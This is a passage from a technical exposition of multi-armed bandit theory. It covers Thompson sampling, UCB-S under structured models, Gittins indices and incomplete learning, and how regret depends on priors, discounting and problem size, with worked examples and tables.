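The first term is the same whichever arms the learner has played, because both arms are equally informative. Thompson sampling therefore cannot keep choosing the wrong arm for lack of evidence. If the average sampling error of each arm is below Δ/4, the probability of a wrong choice is at most exp(−tΔ²/4), and these probabilities sum to at most 4/Δ² over all rounds.

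The rest of Bubeck and Liu's proof limits the damage from larger sampling errors. The result is

regret ≤ Δ + 578/Δ,

and 512 of the 578 comes from a cautious bound on unlucky runs of the best arm. The bound also holds if the payoffs are not normal, provided that they vary no more than a normal distribution with variance 1.

Bubeck and Liu simulated both algorithms with normal payoffs, over 3,000 rounds with Δ = 0.2 and 20,000 rounds with Δ = 0.05. Thompson sampling had lower regret than the midpoint rule, although its proven bound is 36 times as high. In both simulations, that bound exceeded the regret of always playing the wrong arm.

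Treating the log odds as changing continuously gives a much better estimate. On average, the log odds spend 2/Δ² rounds in each unit interval above zero, and about 2eˣ/Δ² rounds in a unit interval around a negative value x. A Bayesian that always plays the more probable arm is wrong only while the log odds are negative, about 2/Δ² rounds in total. Thompson sampling is wrong with probability 1/(1 + eˣ) when the log odds are x. Summing over all rounds gives 4 ln 2/Δ² wrong choices, so its regret is about 2.8/Δ.

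| Two known arms in an unknown order, normal payoffs | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 1/(4Δ) | 1.25 | 5 |
| Best Bayesian with full information, about 1/Δ | 5 | 20 |
| Best Bayesian with bandit feedback, about 2/Δ | 10 | 40 |
| Thompson sampling, about 2.8/Δ | 14 | 55 |
| Proven bound for the midpoint rule | 80 | 320 |
| Proven bound for Thompson sampling | 2,890 | 11,560 |

Bandit feedback doubles the best Bayesian learner's regret in this problem because the learner sees one informative payoff per round instead of two. Thompson sampling adds roughly another 40% because it chooses randomly, sometimes playing the arm that is less likely to be best and gaining no extra information by doing so.

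### Many arms and a known best mean

With more than two arms, Bubeck and colleagues assume that the learner knows the highest mean payoff and a number g, at most 1, such that every suboptimal arm's mean is at least g lower. The learner doesn't know the other means or which arm is best. If any arm's observed average is no more than g/2 below the best mean, the learner plays the arm with the highest observed average. Otherwise, it picks an arm at random, with probability inversely proportional to the squared distance between the arm's observed average and the best mean.

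The random choice keeps the learner from wasting pulls on very bad arms. Suppose one inferior arm has a gap of 0.1 and another a gap of 1. Leaving constants aside, a learner might need 1/0.1², or 100, pulls to rule out the closer arm. If it played both equally often, it would lose 10 on the closer arm and 100 on the worse one. The random rule plays the worse arm about a hundredth as often and loses only about 1 on it. The bound is

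regret ≤ Σ [Δᵢ + 32 ln(5/g)/Δᵢ],

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The logarithm now depends on g instead of T.

Bubeck and Liu obtain a smaller bound with a version of Thompson sampling. Its prior treats every arm as equally likely to be the best and spreads the mean of each other arm evenly over all values at least g below the best. The algorithm also assumes a slightly larger variance than the true one, because the proof requires it. The bound is

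regret ≤ Σ [Δᵢ + (80 + ln(Δᵢ/g))/Δᵢ].

Setting g lower than necessary weakens this guarantee only slightly. For an arm with a gap of 0.2, the bound is 412 if g is 0.02 and 423 if g is 0.002. Under the earlier rule, the bounds are 884 and 1,252.

Knowing the gap without the best mean is not enough, as the example of the safe and risky arms showed.

### The best arm must reveal that it is best

A learner can have constant regret without knowing the best mean or any limit on the gap. Lattimore and Munos give a more general condition for lists of models, which may be infinite. Each model specifies the average payoff of every arm. The condition is that there is some margin m > 0 such that

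if a model gives the true best arm a mean within m of its true mean, that arm is also the best one under that model.

A learner that plays the best arm often enough can estimate its mean to within m. Every model that still fits the estimate then has the same best arm, even if the learner cannot tell which of those models is true.

For a finite list of models, this is essentially Agrawal and colleagues' condition that the confusion set is empty. If no model with a different best arm gives the true best arm exactly the same mean, the smallest difference on the list can serve as the margin. Agrawal and colleagues also constructed a learner whose regret matches their lower bound in the long run.

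One of Lattimore and Munos's examples has two arms and an unknown number θ. If θ is positive, arm 1 pays θ on average and arm 2 pays 0. If θ is negative, arm 1 pays 0 and arm 2 pays −θ. The learner knows only that one arm has a positive mean and the other a mean of zero. If θ is 0.2, any model that puts arm 1's mean less than 0.2 from the true mean gives arm 1 a positive mean, so arm 1 is the best arm in that model. The condition therefore holds with m = 0.2.

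Their example of the company deciding whether to buy advertising satisfies the condition only when the advertising is profitable, because the company can then learn this from the returns. If the advertising loses money, the condition fails for the same reason as with the safe and risky arms, and no learner that does well in both cases can avoid logarithmic regret.

### UCB restricted to possible models

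Lattimore and Munos turn the condition into an algorithm, UCB-S. In each round it keeps only the models that fit the evidence so far, meaning those for which every arm i satisfies

|model's mean for arm i − observed average of arm i| < √(2ασ² ln t / nᵢ).

Here nᵢ is the number of times the learner has played arm i, σ² is an upper limit on the variability of payoffs, and α controls the amount of exploration. UCB-S then plays the arm with the highest mean under any remaining model. (The paper's algorithm box leaves out the factor of 2, which the proofs use. *A Novel Confidence-Based Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2020) includes it in its restatement.)

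Ordinary UCB gives each arm its own optimistic estimate. UCB-S allows only combinations of means that some model on the list permits, so playing one arm can lower the optimistic estimate for another.

Constant regret follows in three steps if the condition holds:

- As with UCB, the learner plays each inferior arm only about ln t times in t rounds. It therefore plays the best arm in most rounds.
- The interval around the best arm's mean keeps shrinking until it is narrower than the margin m. From then on, if the intervals contain the true means, every remaining model has the same best arm and UCB-S plays it.
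- The intervals can miss a true mean, but with K arms and α = 4 the chance of this in round t is at most 2K/t³. The sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

The learner's regret therefore grows logarithmically for a limited time and then stops growing, except for a bounded amount due to misleading confidence intervals. In the example with θ = 0.2 and payoffs of variance 1, the time limit in Lattimore and Munos's theorem is about 15,400 rounds, and total regret is at most about 1,540. For small margins, the bound is of order ln(1/m)/Δ for each inferior arm. A smaller margin prolongs exploration, but the bound grows only logarithmically with the added time.

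Lattimore and Munos compared UCB-S with ordinary UCB on several problems of this kind, averaging 500 runs for each setting. UCB-S usually had lower regret. In the advertising problem, it did much better when advertising was worthwhile, a case in which ordinary UCB had logarithmic regret. When advertising lost money, ordinary UCB did slightly better. UCB-S could not use the structure in that case, and it also ran with a larger exploration setting, α = 4 instead of 2.

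Optimism can also keep UCB-S from playing useful arms. Jun and Zhang (2020), in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, describe a problem with many ordinary arms and a few "cheating" arms, which have lower mean rewards that together encode the index of the best ordinary arm in binary. Ten cheating arms are enough to identify the best of 1,024 ordinary arms. UCB-S never plays the cheating arms, because none of them is the best arm under any model.

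The true model in this example has confusing alternatives, so regret must grow logarithmically, but the coefficient depends on the learner. If the best ordinary arm is ahead of the others by 0.01 and the cheating arms have means of 0 or 0.5, the coefficient of ln T is, ignoring constant factors, about 40 for a learner that reads the code and 100,000 for UCB-S. For any finite list of models, Jun and Zhang's algorithm, CROP, comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible coefficient, and its regret is bounded whenever the confusion set is empty.

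A problem can also satisfy the condition for only some arms. *A Unified Approach to Translate Classical Bandit Algorithms* (Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a service that recommends films to anonymous visitors. The service has data on how ratings vary with age but doesn't have a particular visitor's age. A high rating for *Frozen* suggests a young visitor, who will probably also like *Finding Nemo*.

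Gupta and colleagues' algorithms first use the observed ratings to estimate the hidden characteristic, then discard the arms that cannot be best for any plausible value and run UCB or Thompson sampling on the rest. They play an inferior arm only a bounded number of times if the best arm's payoffs can rule it out, and about ln T times otherwise. Total regret is therefore bounded if the best arm's payoffs rule out every other arm. Lattimore and Munos had left open how to adapt Thompson sampling to such problems. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on film ratings, the Thompson version consistently had the lowest regret.

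### Knowing only the best mean

A learner that knows the best mean but no lower limit on the gap falls between these cases. Suppose arm 1 has mean 0 and arm 2 has mean −1, and the learner knows only that the better arm has mean 0. Knowing arm 1's exact mean would identify it as the best arm, but the learner can only estimate that mean. Its prior knowledge also allows models in which arm 2 is best and arm 1's mean is arbitrarily close to 0, such as −0.001 or −0.000001, so no margin m exists.

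UCB-S has logarithmic regret here. No matter how precisely it has measured arm 1, that arm's mean could still be slightly negative, so UCB-S keeps returning to arm 2 to check. Bounded regret is still achievable on each fixed problem. Bubeck and colleagues report that Lai and Robbins had already found such a strategy, for the case where the best mean is known, in another 1984 paper. It remained unclear how large the bound must be when the gap is small.

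Theorem 8 of Bubeck and colleagues seemed to answer this. It states that for any learner and any T, there is a problem with best mean 0 and some gap Δ of at most 1 on which

regret ≥ ln(T/139) / (2Δ).

This would be consistent with bounded regret on each fixed problem, because the gap that produces the most regret could change with T. But it would rule out any bound proportional to 1/Δ that held for all gaps at once.

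On the paper's publication page, Bubeck and colleagues state that the proof is not correct and that they do not know whether the theorem holds. One error in the published proof is that it gives each wrong choice a weight of Δ instead of Δ². The weight should be Δ² because the theorem concerns regret multiplied by Δ, and regret is already Δ times the number of wrong choices. With the correct weight, the same calculation yields a lower bound that does not grow with T.

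Lattimore and Munos go further and report an algorithm that contradicts the theorem. It is for the same family of problems, in which either arm 1 pays 0 and arm 2 pays −1, or arm 1 pays −Δ and arm 2 pays 0. The algorithm tries both arms several times. If arm 2 looks bad, it stays with arm 1 until that arm's average over n plays falls below

−√(5 ln ln n / n).

If arm 1 has mean 0, its average is unlikely ever to cross this line, and regret is bounded. If its mean is −Δ, the average crosses after about ln ln(1/Δ)/Δ² plays. Each of these plays adds Δ to the regret, so the total is of order ln ln(1/Δ)/Δ.

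Under Theorem 8, regret multiplied by Δ must grow like ln T for some gap. Here the product is at most of order ln ln T. When arm 2 is best, regret after T rounds cannot exceed ΔT, so the product is at most Δ²T, which is less than 1 for gaps below 1/√T. For larger gaps, the product is of order ln ln(1/Δ), which is at most of order ln ln T.

The algorithm exploits an asymmetry in the problem, where wrongly staying with arm 1 loses only Δ per round but wrongly staying with arm 2 loses 1. Lattimore and Munos suggest that a version of the theorem might hold for a symmetric problem. They did not know whether their ln ln(1/Δ) factor was necessary.

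### Free observations

Some learners occasionally see an arm's reward without playing it. A gambler can watch people at nearby machines, and a company may set aside a small share of its advertising purely to collect data. Degenne and colleagues study a bandit learner that gets such an observation in a fraction f of rounds. They prove that regret is bounded for any f above zero, even if the learner has no list of models and doesn't know the means or gaps.

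A simple rule achieves this for two arms. The learner always plays the arm with the higher observed average and uses the free observations to check the arms in turn. This amounts to follow-the-leader with full information arriving about once every 1/f rounds, and the regret is of order 1/(fΔ).

UCB does much better if it counts free observations together with its own plays when calculating averages and bonuses. By round t, it needs a number of observations of an inferior arm proportional to ln t. Free observations arrive at a constant rate f, so their total eventually exceeds this number, and UCB no longer has to play the arm to learn about it. The resulting regret is of order ln(1/f)/Δ when f is small compared with the squared gap, Δ².

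Suppose there are two arms with a gap of 0.5, and free observations are split equally between them. Degenne and colleagues use a bonus of √(6 ln t/n), so UCB needs about 24 ln t observations of the inferior arm in the long run. The table assumes that averages equal true means and ignores the best arm's bonus.

| Free observations | Round after which UCB stops playing the inferior arm | Total regret |
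|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 rounds | 48,000 | about 120 |
| One in 100,000 rounds | 4,800,000 | about 170 |
| None | never | grows like 12 ln T |

When free observations are a hundred times rarer, exploration ends a hundred times later, but regret rises by less than half.

Degenne and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order ln(1/f)/Δ, apart from slower-growing terms, for every algorithm that is at least as reliable as UCB across all problems. Over a fixed number of rounds T, with K arms that all have gap Δ, the observations make a noticeable difference only when their total number, fT, reaches about K/Δ². For two arms with a gap of 0.5, that is about eight observations, whatever the value of T.

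Degenne and colleagues conclude from their analysis that a learner that can choose which arm to observe should use its early free observations to eliminate the worst arms and play only the remaining ones. They also tested a simpler method, in which the learner plays the arm with the highest UCB index and observes the one with the second highest. The regret of this method soon levelled off in a simulation with five arms and a free observation in a tenth of rounds, but they did not prove a bound for it.

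## How Bayesian bandit learners perform

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each model, but it does not determine which arm to play. Researchers call several methods of choosing an arm "Bayesian", and their regret differs greatly.

A greedy Bayesian plays the arm with the highest expected payoff under its current posterior. Thompson sampling plays each arm with probability equal to that arm's posterior probability of being the best. A Bayes-optimal learner picks the strategy with the highest expected total payoff over all remaining rounds, including what it could gain later from the information each play provides.

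In the earlier example of a safe and a risky arm, the Bayes-optimal learner has a Bayes regret of about 15 after a million rounds, while the greedy learner's is about 75,000. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) cites a proof that, for any prior over two arms, Thompson sampling has at most twice the lowest possible Bayes regret, so its Bayes regret in this example is at most about 31.

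Planning ahead requires much more computation than the other two methods. As Kaufmann explains, the learner has to work backwards from the last round through every posterior it might reach. For two coins with unknown success rates, Kaufmann computed the Bayes regret of the optimal strategy only up to 70 rounds.

### Why greedy play fails

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies greedy play by a crowd. Customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review. Because each customer buys only once, none has a reason to experiment for the benefit of later customers, and together they act like a single greedy learner.

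Suppose everyone knows that product 1 satisfies 60% of buyers, while product 2 satisfies a share that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Product 2 has an expected share of 50%, so nobody ever buys it. But it has a 40% chance of being better than product 1, and the average loss is 0.08 per customer, however many customers arrive.

In this example, reviews of product 1 provide no new information. Banihashem and colleagues prove that greedy play also fails when both products are uncertain, even if reviews of one are informative about the other. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and arm 1's prior mean is higher than arm 2's by d, then

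probability that the learner never plays arm 2 ≥ d.

The proof tracks the learner's estimate of arm 1's lead over arm 2. The estimate starts at d, and its expected value stays at d as evidence arrives. The tracking stops when the learner first plays arm 2, or at the end if it never does, and the expected value at that point is still d. A greedy learner plays arm 2 only when the estimated lead is zero or less. If the learner never plays arm 2, the final estimate is at most 1. The probability that the learner never plays arm 2 must therefore be at least d.

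The learner may be right to avoid arm 2, but if the prior density is above some positive number everywhere, there is a fixed positive chance that arm 2 is clearly better and the learner never tries it. Bayes regret then grows linearly in T, even though the prior is correct and the learner updates exactly.

If a greedy learner uses plain averages and starts with N observations of each arm, the chance that it never plays the better arm again is at least of order 1/√N when the gap between the arms' mean rewards is small compared with 1/√N. Starting with a hundred times as many observations may therefore reduce this risk only tenfold.

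Banihashem and colleagues also allow customers to be somewhat optimistic or pessimistic, as long as their estimates stay within √(η/n) of the average of n reviews. The chance of failure then falls at most exponentially in η. For it to be as small as 1/T, η must grow like ln T, as it does in UCB. If only a fixed fraction of customers are this optimistic, they still collect enough evidence for everyone else, and total regret is again of order log T.

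### Smooth priors and the extra logarithm

A Bayes-optimal learner avoids linear regret, but under smooth priors its Bayes regret still grows on the order of (log T)², as Lai (1987) showed in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. The extra logarithm comes from near-ties between the arms.

To see how, suppose there are two arms, payoffs are normal with variance 1, and the prior density of the gap near zero is c. For a given gap Δ, a good learner has a regret of about 2 ln(TΔ²)/Δ. Gaps below 1/√T are too small to detect in T rounds, but they are also so rare and so harmless that together they add less than c to Bayes regret. Averaging over the larger gaps gives

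Bayes regret ≈ c ∫ 2 ln(TΔ²)/Δ dΔ = (c/2)(ln T)²,

where the integral runs from 1/√T to 1.

Apart from the logarithm inside the integral, every tenfold range of gaps contributes the same amount of regret. Gaps between 0.01 and 0.1 are about a tenth as common as gaps between 0.1 and 1, but each leads to about ten times as much regret. As T grows, the integral covers more of these ranges.

If both means have normal priors with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1, then c is 0.56 and the formula gives a Bayes regret of about 54 after a million rounds. If the prior covers only a finite list of models, there is a smallest positive gap, so a learner can keep Bayes regret from growing faster than log T.

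Lai achieved this rate with a version of UCB in which the bonus depends on ln(T/n) instead of ln t, where n is the number of times the learner has played the arm, so the bonus shrinks faster for arms it has played often. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, later proved a bound for this rule that holds at any T and has the same coefficient of ln T as the Lai-Robbins lower bound. So a rule that is nearly optimal on average over a smooth prior can also be nearly optimal on each fixed problem.

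Lai's result on Bayes regret describes the limit of large T. Atsidakou and colleagues give the first logarithmic bounds for finite T. They study BayesUCB, which plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound under the posterior. For K arms with normal payoffs of variance σ² and normal priors, their first bound is

Bayes regret ≤ 8σ² ln T × (expected sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms) + lower-order terms,

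where any gap below 1/T counts as 1/T. This looks like a bound of order log T, but the expected sum itself grows like ln T because of near-ties. A second bound makes this explicit and has the same (ln T)² rate as Lai's lower bound, with a coefficient 16 times as large. In the example with a prior standard deviation of 1, the second bound is about 1,700 after a million rounds, and almost half of that comes from lower-order terms.

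Atsidakou and colleagues' bound for BayesUCB improves as the prior becomes more informative, and it falls to a constant when the prior variance is small enough. Their corresponding bound for UCB1, which ignores the prior, remains logarithmic. They did not extend the proof to Thompson sampling, because one step requires the learner to play the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.

### Discounting and the Gittins index

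Economists usually assume that a learner discounts later payoffs, so a payoff t rounds from now counts βᵗ as much as one today, where β is a discount factor below 1. With β = 0.99, a payoff 100 rounds away counts 37% as much, and one 1,000 rounds away counts 0.004% as much. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − β), is then 100 rounds.

John Gittins proved in 1979 that discounting makes the optimal strategy much simpler if the arms are independent under the prior. The learner can give each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, and always play the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the highest fixed price per play at which the learner would still find it worthwhile to start playing that arm, if it could stop at any time. Each index depends only on the learner's beliefs about that arm.

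The index is always at least the arm's expected immediate payoff. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the difference the learning component because it reflects the chance to learn about the arm by playing it.

Suppose a learner with β = 0.99 has two machines. It knows that the safe machine wins half the time. The unknown machine is equally likely to be good, winning with probability 0.6, or bad, winning with probability 0.4. We can calculate its index exactly, since each win multiplies the odds that it is good by 1.5 and each loss divides them by 1.5.

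| Losses minus wins on the unknown machine | Odds that it is bad | Expected payoff | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.578 |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 0.423 | 0.504 |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 0.416 | 0.484 |

The safe machine has an index of 0.5, so the learner keeps playing the unknown machine even when it expects to win only 42.3% of the time. It switches to the safe machine once losses exceed wins by six.

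### Why an optimal learner may settle on the wrong arm

In this example, the switch is permanent, because the safe machine provides no evidence about the other one.

If the unknown machine is good, its losses will at some point exceed its wins by six with probability (0.4/0.6)⁶, or 8.8%. From then on, the learner's regret grows by 0.1 per round. Averaged over all runs, this adds about 8,800 to regret over a million rounds, and regret grows linearly with T.

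The strategy is still the best one for a learner with this discount factor. Abandoning a good machine loses at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 in discounted reward, however long the mistake lasts. When the learner switches, the odds are 11 to one that the machine is bad, so the expected loss from further testing exceeds the expected gain.

An optimal learner can settle on an inferior arm with positive probability, which economists call incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 with a model of a shop that experiments with prices. In *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000), Brezzi and Lai found that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a more general bandit model.

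A Gittins index changes only when the learner plays the arm, whereas UCB's index for a neglected arm keeps rising. According to *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019), the Gittins index for a patient learner with normal beliefs is close to an upper confidence bound whose confidence level depends on the effective horizon. A fixed discount factor therefore fixes the confidence level, which leaves a fixed chance that the learner abandons the best arm.

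An impatient learner may not explore at all. In an example from Fudenberg and He's *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), commuters choose between a road with a known expected delay of 0.5 and an unfamiliar road whose delay they expect to be 0.75. If β is below one third, nobody ever tries the unfamiliar road, even though it would have no delay while empty.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, show that complete learning is optimal in some discounted problems but not in others. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (1989), they prove that there is always a nearly optimal strategy that lets the learner discover every parameter the data can identify.

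Two strategies can have nearly the same discounted payoff but very different regret in the long run. In the example with two machines, suppose the learner follows the Gittins index for 2,000 rounds and then switches to UCB. The switch reduces its expected discounted payoff by less than a ten-millionth of a win, because payoffs after round 2,000 count for so little. But its undiscounted regret now grows logarithmically instead of linearly.

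A learner can also give future rewards more weight over time. In *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, Gutin and Farias combine approximate Gittins indices with a discount factor that rises towards 1, and show that regret then matches the Lai-Robbins lower bound.

### What happens as the learner becomes more patient

The next table shows the two-machine example for different discount factors. The chance of abandoning a good machine falls quickly as the learner becomes more patient, but it is never zero.

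| Discount factor β | Excess losses before the learner gives up | Chance of abandoning a good machine | Long-run loss per round if the machine is good | Total discounted Bayes regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 44% | 0.044 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 8.8% | 0.0088 | 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1.2% | 0.0012 | 3.2 |
| 0.9999 | 17 | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 4.7 |

Fudenberg and He prove a general result of this kind. They measure regret by

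(1 − λ) × expected sum of λᵗ × (loss in round t),

where λ is a discount factor used to evaluate the outcome, which may differ from the learner's own β. The factor 1 − λ turns the discounted total into an average per round. Their Theorem 1 states that this average goes to zero as β approaches 1, uniformly over all possible truths. Uniformly means that even the truth with the highest regret has an average close to zero once the learner is patient enough. The evaluation horizon can be much longer than the learner's own, but not vanishingly short in comparison.

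The theorem requires that there are finitely many possible outcomes and that the prior's density stays between two fixed positive multiples of a reference prior's density. The reference prior gives each arm's outcome probabilities an independent Dirichlet distribution. The condition on the prior allows beliefs about different arms to be correlated, but it excludes any prior that gives a single model positive weight. It therefore excludes the perfect Bayesian with a finite list of models, including the learner in the table.

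Fudenberg and He show by example why they need such a restriction. Arm A always pays 0.5 and arm B always pays 1, but the prior gives 90% probability to a pessimistic model in which A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 0. It spreads the other 10% over all possible payoff distributions. Every optimal learner plays A forever, no matter how patient it is. Any other payoff from A would rule out the pessimistic model without the risk of playing B, so waiting always seems better than trying B. But A always pays 0.5, so the learner grows more certain of the pessimistic model and loses 0.5 per round relative to playing B.

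This cannot happen to a patient learner if the true model is on a finite list. Fudenberg and He compare the optimal learner with one that tries every arm a fixed number of times and then stays with the one that did best. The comparison shows that the optimal learner's total discounted regret, averaged over its beliefs, is at most of order H^(2/3), where H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − β). This bound holds without their restriction on the prior. Dividing it by the true model's prior weight λ, as in the earlier conversion from Bayes regret to regret, gives a bound of order H^(2/3)/λ on regret under the true model. The bound per round is of order 1/(λH^(1/3)), which goes to zero as H grows.

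None of these results bounds total regret by a constant. In the table, total discounted Bayes regret rises from 0.35 to 4.7 as the learner becomes more patient, although the average per round falls. Fudenberg and He leave the exact rate of convergence open. For any fixed β below 1, the long-run average loss can stay above zero. Undiscounted regret then grows linearly, even if the slope is tiny.

### How Thompson sampling depends on the prior

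Thompson sampling does not abandon an arm permanently while the arm still has a chance of being best, but it may play it very rarely. Liu and Li study how its regret depends on p, the prior weight of the true model. They consider two arms and two models and find that, over the hardest problems for a given T, regret is of order

- √(T/p) when p is small,
- √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

Their upper bounds assume that no single payoff can change the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor.

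Suppose the prior probability p of the true model is small, and arm 2 wins half the time under both models. Arm 1 wins with probability ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the other. Only plays of arm 1 provide evidence about which model is true, about 8Δ² nats each. At first, Thompson sampling plays arm 1 in only a fraction p of rounds, so collecting one nat takes about 1/(8pΔ²) rounds. Liu and Li choose Δ = 1/√(8pT), which makes this equal to T. The learner then plays the wrong arm in most of the T rounds, and its regret is close to ΔT = √(T/(8p)).

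In the opposite case, the prior puts most of its weight, p, on the true model. Arm 1 wins half the time under both models, while arm 2 wins slightly less often under the true model and slightly more often under the other. Thompson sampling plays arm 2 in at most a fraction 1 − p of rounds on average. If the true gap between the arms' win rates is Δ = 1/√(8(1 − p)T), its regret over T rounds is therefore at most √((1 − p)T/8).

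With 10,000 rounds, the hardest gap is 0.035 whether the true model's prior weight p is 0.01 or 0.99. Regret is close to 354 when p = 0.01 and at most 3.5 when p = 0.99. Liu and Li prove lower bounds of only 4.2 and 0.7 for these cases, because their proofs use cautious constants.

These square roots apply to the hardest problem for each T. That problem changes with T because the difficult gap shrinks as T grows. For a fixed pair of models, Thompson sampling's regret grows at most logarithmically, since its Bayes regret is at most twice the lowest possible. In the earlier problem of two known arms in an unknown order, its regret stays bounded.

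Liu and Li's proof uses a property of Bayes' rule that holds whatever the learner plays. If w is the posterior weight of the true model, the expected value of 1/w never changes. In the coin game, w starts at 0.5, so 1/w is 2. If the heads-coin is the true one, w rises to 0.6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 0.4 with probability 0.4, so the average of 1/w is 0.6/0.6 + 0.4/0.4, which is still 2. The chance of w ever falling from 0.5 to 0.01 is therefore at most 2%.

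A low prior weight has a similar effect on algorithms that do not use Bayes' rule. Liu and Li compare Thompson sampling with EXP4, an algorithm related to Exp3 that can treat each model as an expert and use the prior as starting weights. For two arms and two models, EXP4's worst-case bounds depend on p in the same way as Thompson sampling's, apart from logarithmic factors.

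## How regret depends on the number of models, outcomes and actions

Liu and Li's results are for two models and two arms. Longer lists usually mean higher regret, but how much higher depends on what the list contains. Four different numbers can describe the size of a problem:

- M, the number of models in a Bayesian's prior
- S, the number of possible outcomes in a round
- K, the number of actions, or arms
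- d, the number of dimensions along which a continuous family of models varies

An investor who bets on a coin with three possible biases has M = 3 and S = 2. If the investor runs UCB on the three models, K is also 3. If the investor instead considers every possible bias, M is infinite and d is 1.

| Quantity | Setting | Contribution to regret | Effect of doubling the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
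| Models, M | Bayesian with equal prior weights, logarithmic payoffs, full information | ln M | Adds 0.69 nats |
| Outcomes, S | The same Bayesian, compared with the best bet in hindsight | (S − 1)/2 | Adds S/2 nats |
| Dimensions, d | Bayesian with a smooth prior over a continuum | (d/2) ln T | Doubles the coefficient of ln T |
| Arms, K, with fixed gaps | UCB1 | Σ 8 ln T/Δ over the inferior arms | Adds a multiple of ln T for each new inferior arm |
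| Arms, K, with the hardest gaps for each T | Best possible bandit learner | Of order √(KT) | Multiplies regret by about 1.4 |

The contributions of M and S do not grow with T. The number of outcomes matters much more to a learner without a short list of models. An investor who considers every distribution over S outcomes has d = S − 1, so their regret includes the term ((S − 1)/2) ln T. With ten outcomes and 10,000 rounds, this term is 41 nats, while the hindsight term is only 4.5 nats.

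The number of actions does not appear in the first three rows or in the earlier full-information bound for ordinary choices, which is 2 ln M/g for equal prior weights. Adding an action raises that bound only if it narrows the gap g between the best action and the next best.

### One extra model

Easley and colleagues simulated the effect of a longer list of models in a market with two outcomes and q = (0.7, 0.3). Agent 1 considers the models (0.8, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). Agent 2 considers the same three plus (0.5, 0.5). Both agents start with equal wealth.

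In one simulation, both agents are Bayesians with equal weights on their models. In the long run, agent 1 has a third of the wealth of an investor who started with the same amount and always bet q, and agent 2 has a quarter. The ratio of their wealth is therefore

(1/3)/(1/4) = 4/3,

which gives agent 1 about 57% of the market and agent 2 about 43%. The difference is permanent, because by then both agents are making almost the same bets.

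Most of the difference appears early. At any time, agent 2 has three quarters of agent 1's wealth plus a quarter of what agent 2 would have had by always betting (0.5, 0.5), and the second amount soon becomes negligible. In a run where the first outcome occurs exactly 70% of the time, agent 2's share is 43.1% after 50 rounds, close to its limit of 42.9%.

How much wealth an agent loses by adding a model depends on the prior weight it gives that model. If agent 2 had given (0.5, 0.5) a weight of 1% and divided the rest equally among its other models, it would have ended with 99% of agent 1's wealth.

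In another simulation, both agents run UCB with their models as arms. Adding the model (0.5, 0.5), which has a relative entropy of 0.082 nats, raises the sum of inverse gaps in UCB's bound from about 82 to 94. Agent 1 did better in the initial learning phase, but the two agents were comparable in the long run. Easley and colleagues attribute the long-run result to the continuing randomness of the learners' choices, which eliminates the early difference in wealth.

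This is weak evidence that adding a model does not increase UCB's loss. The same calculation gives UCB1 a loss of about 136 nats over 10,000 rounds with three models and about 215 nats with four. The learner would use the model (0.5, 0.5) about 1,100 times, with a higher average loss than for any other model. A difference of 79 nats would leave agent 2 with almost no wealth.

This may happen because the agents' own bets determine the prices. When one agent owns nearly the whole market, its wealth grows at almost the same rate whichever model it uses. If it judges models by that growth, it can no longer tell which is best, and the other agent may catch up.

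### Thompson sampling under any prior

UCB's logarithmic bound becomes useless when gaps are tiny. Bubeck and Liu give a bound for Thompson sampling that does not depend on the gaps. For K arms, payoffs between 0 and 1, and any prior,

Bayes regret ≤ 14√(KT).

They also cite a matching lower bound. For some priors, every algorithm has a Bayes regret of at least √(KT)/20, so only the constant in the upper bound can improve.

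The hardest problems have a gap of about √(K/T). Identifying an arm with gap Δ takes about 1/Δ² plays, which is T/K at this gap, so testing all K arms takes all T rounds. Most of those rounds lose about √(K/T) each, so the total regret is of order √(KT).

Bubeck and Liu's proof compares Thompson sampling with an upper confidence bound that the algorithm never calculates. Given the evidence so far, the model it draws has the same distribution as the true model. The arm it plays therefore has the same distribution as the best arm, and the expected confidence bounds of the two are equal. This splits the regret of each round into two parts:

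- the amount by which the best arm's true mean exceeds its confidence bound
- the amount by which the played arm's confidence bound exceeds its true mean.

For an arm played n times, the proof uses a bonus of √(ln(T/(Kn))/n), which falls to zero once the arm has been played T/K times. The first part then adds up to at most 6√(KT) over all rounds, and the second to at most 7.6√(KT).

With K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, the upper bound is 4,427 and the lower bound is 16. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) narrow this range in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* by proving that the lowest possible Bayes regret is at most √(2KT) under any prior, which is 447 here. As in Foster and Rakhlin's result, the Bayes regret for the least favourable prior equals the smallest worst-case regret. Some learner can therefore keep its hindsight regret below √(2KT) without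 a prior, even against an adversary, but the proof does not show how to construct one.

As with Liu and Li's square roots, the least favourable prior changes with T, so regret under a fixed prior can still be constant.

### The information ratio

A learner that is almost certain which action is best should have lower regret than one with no idea, but 14√(KT) is the same for both. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, give a bound that depends on this initial uncertainty. They measure it by entropy. If action a has prior probability pₐ of being the best, the entropy is

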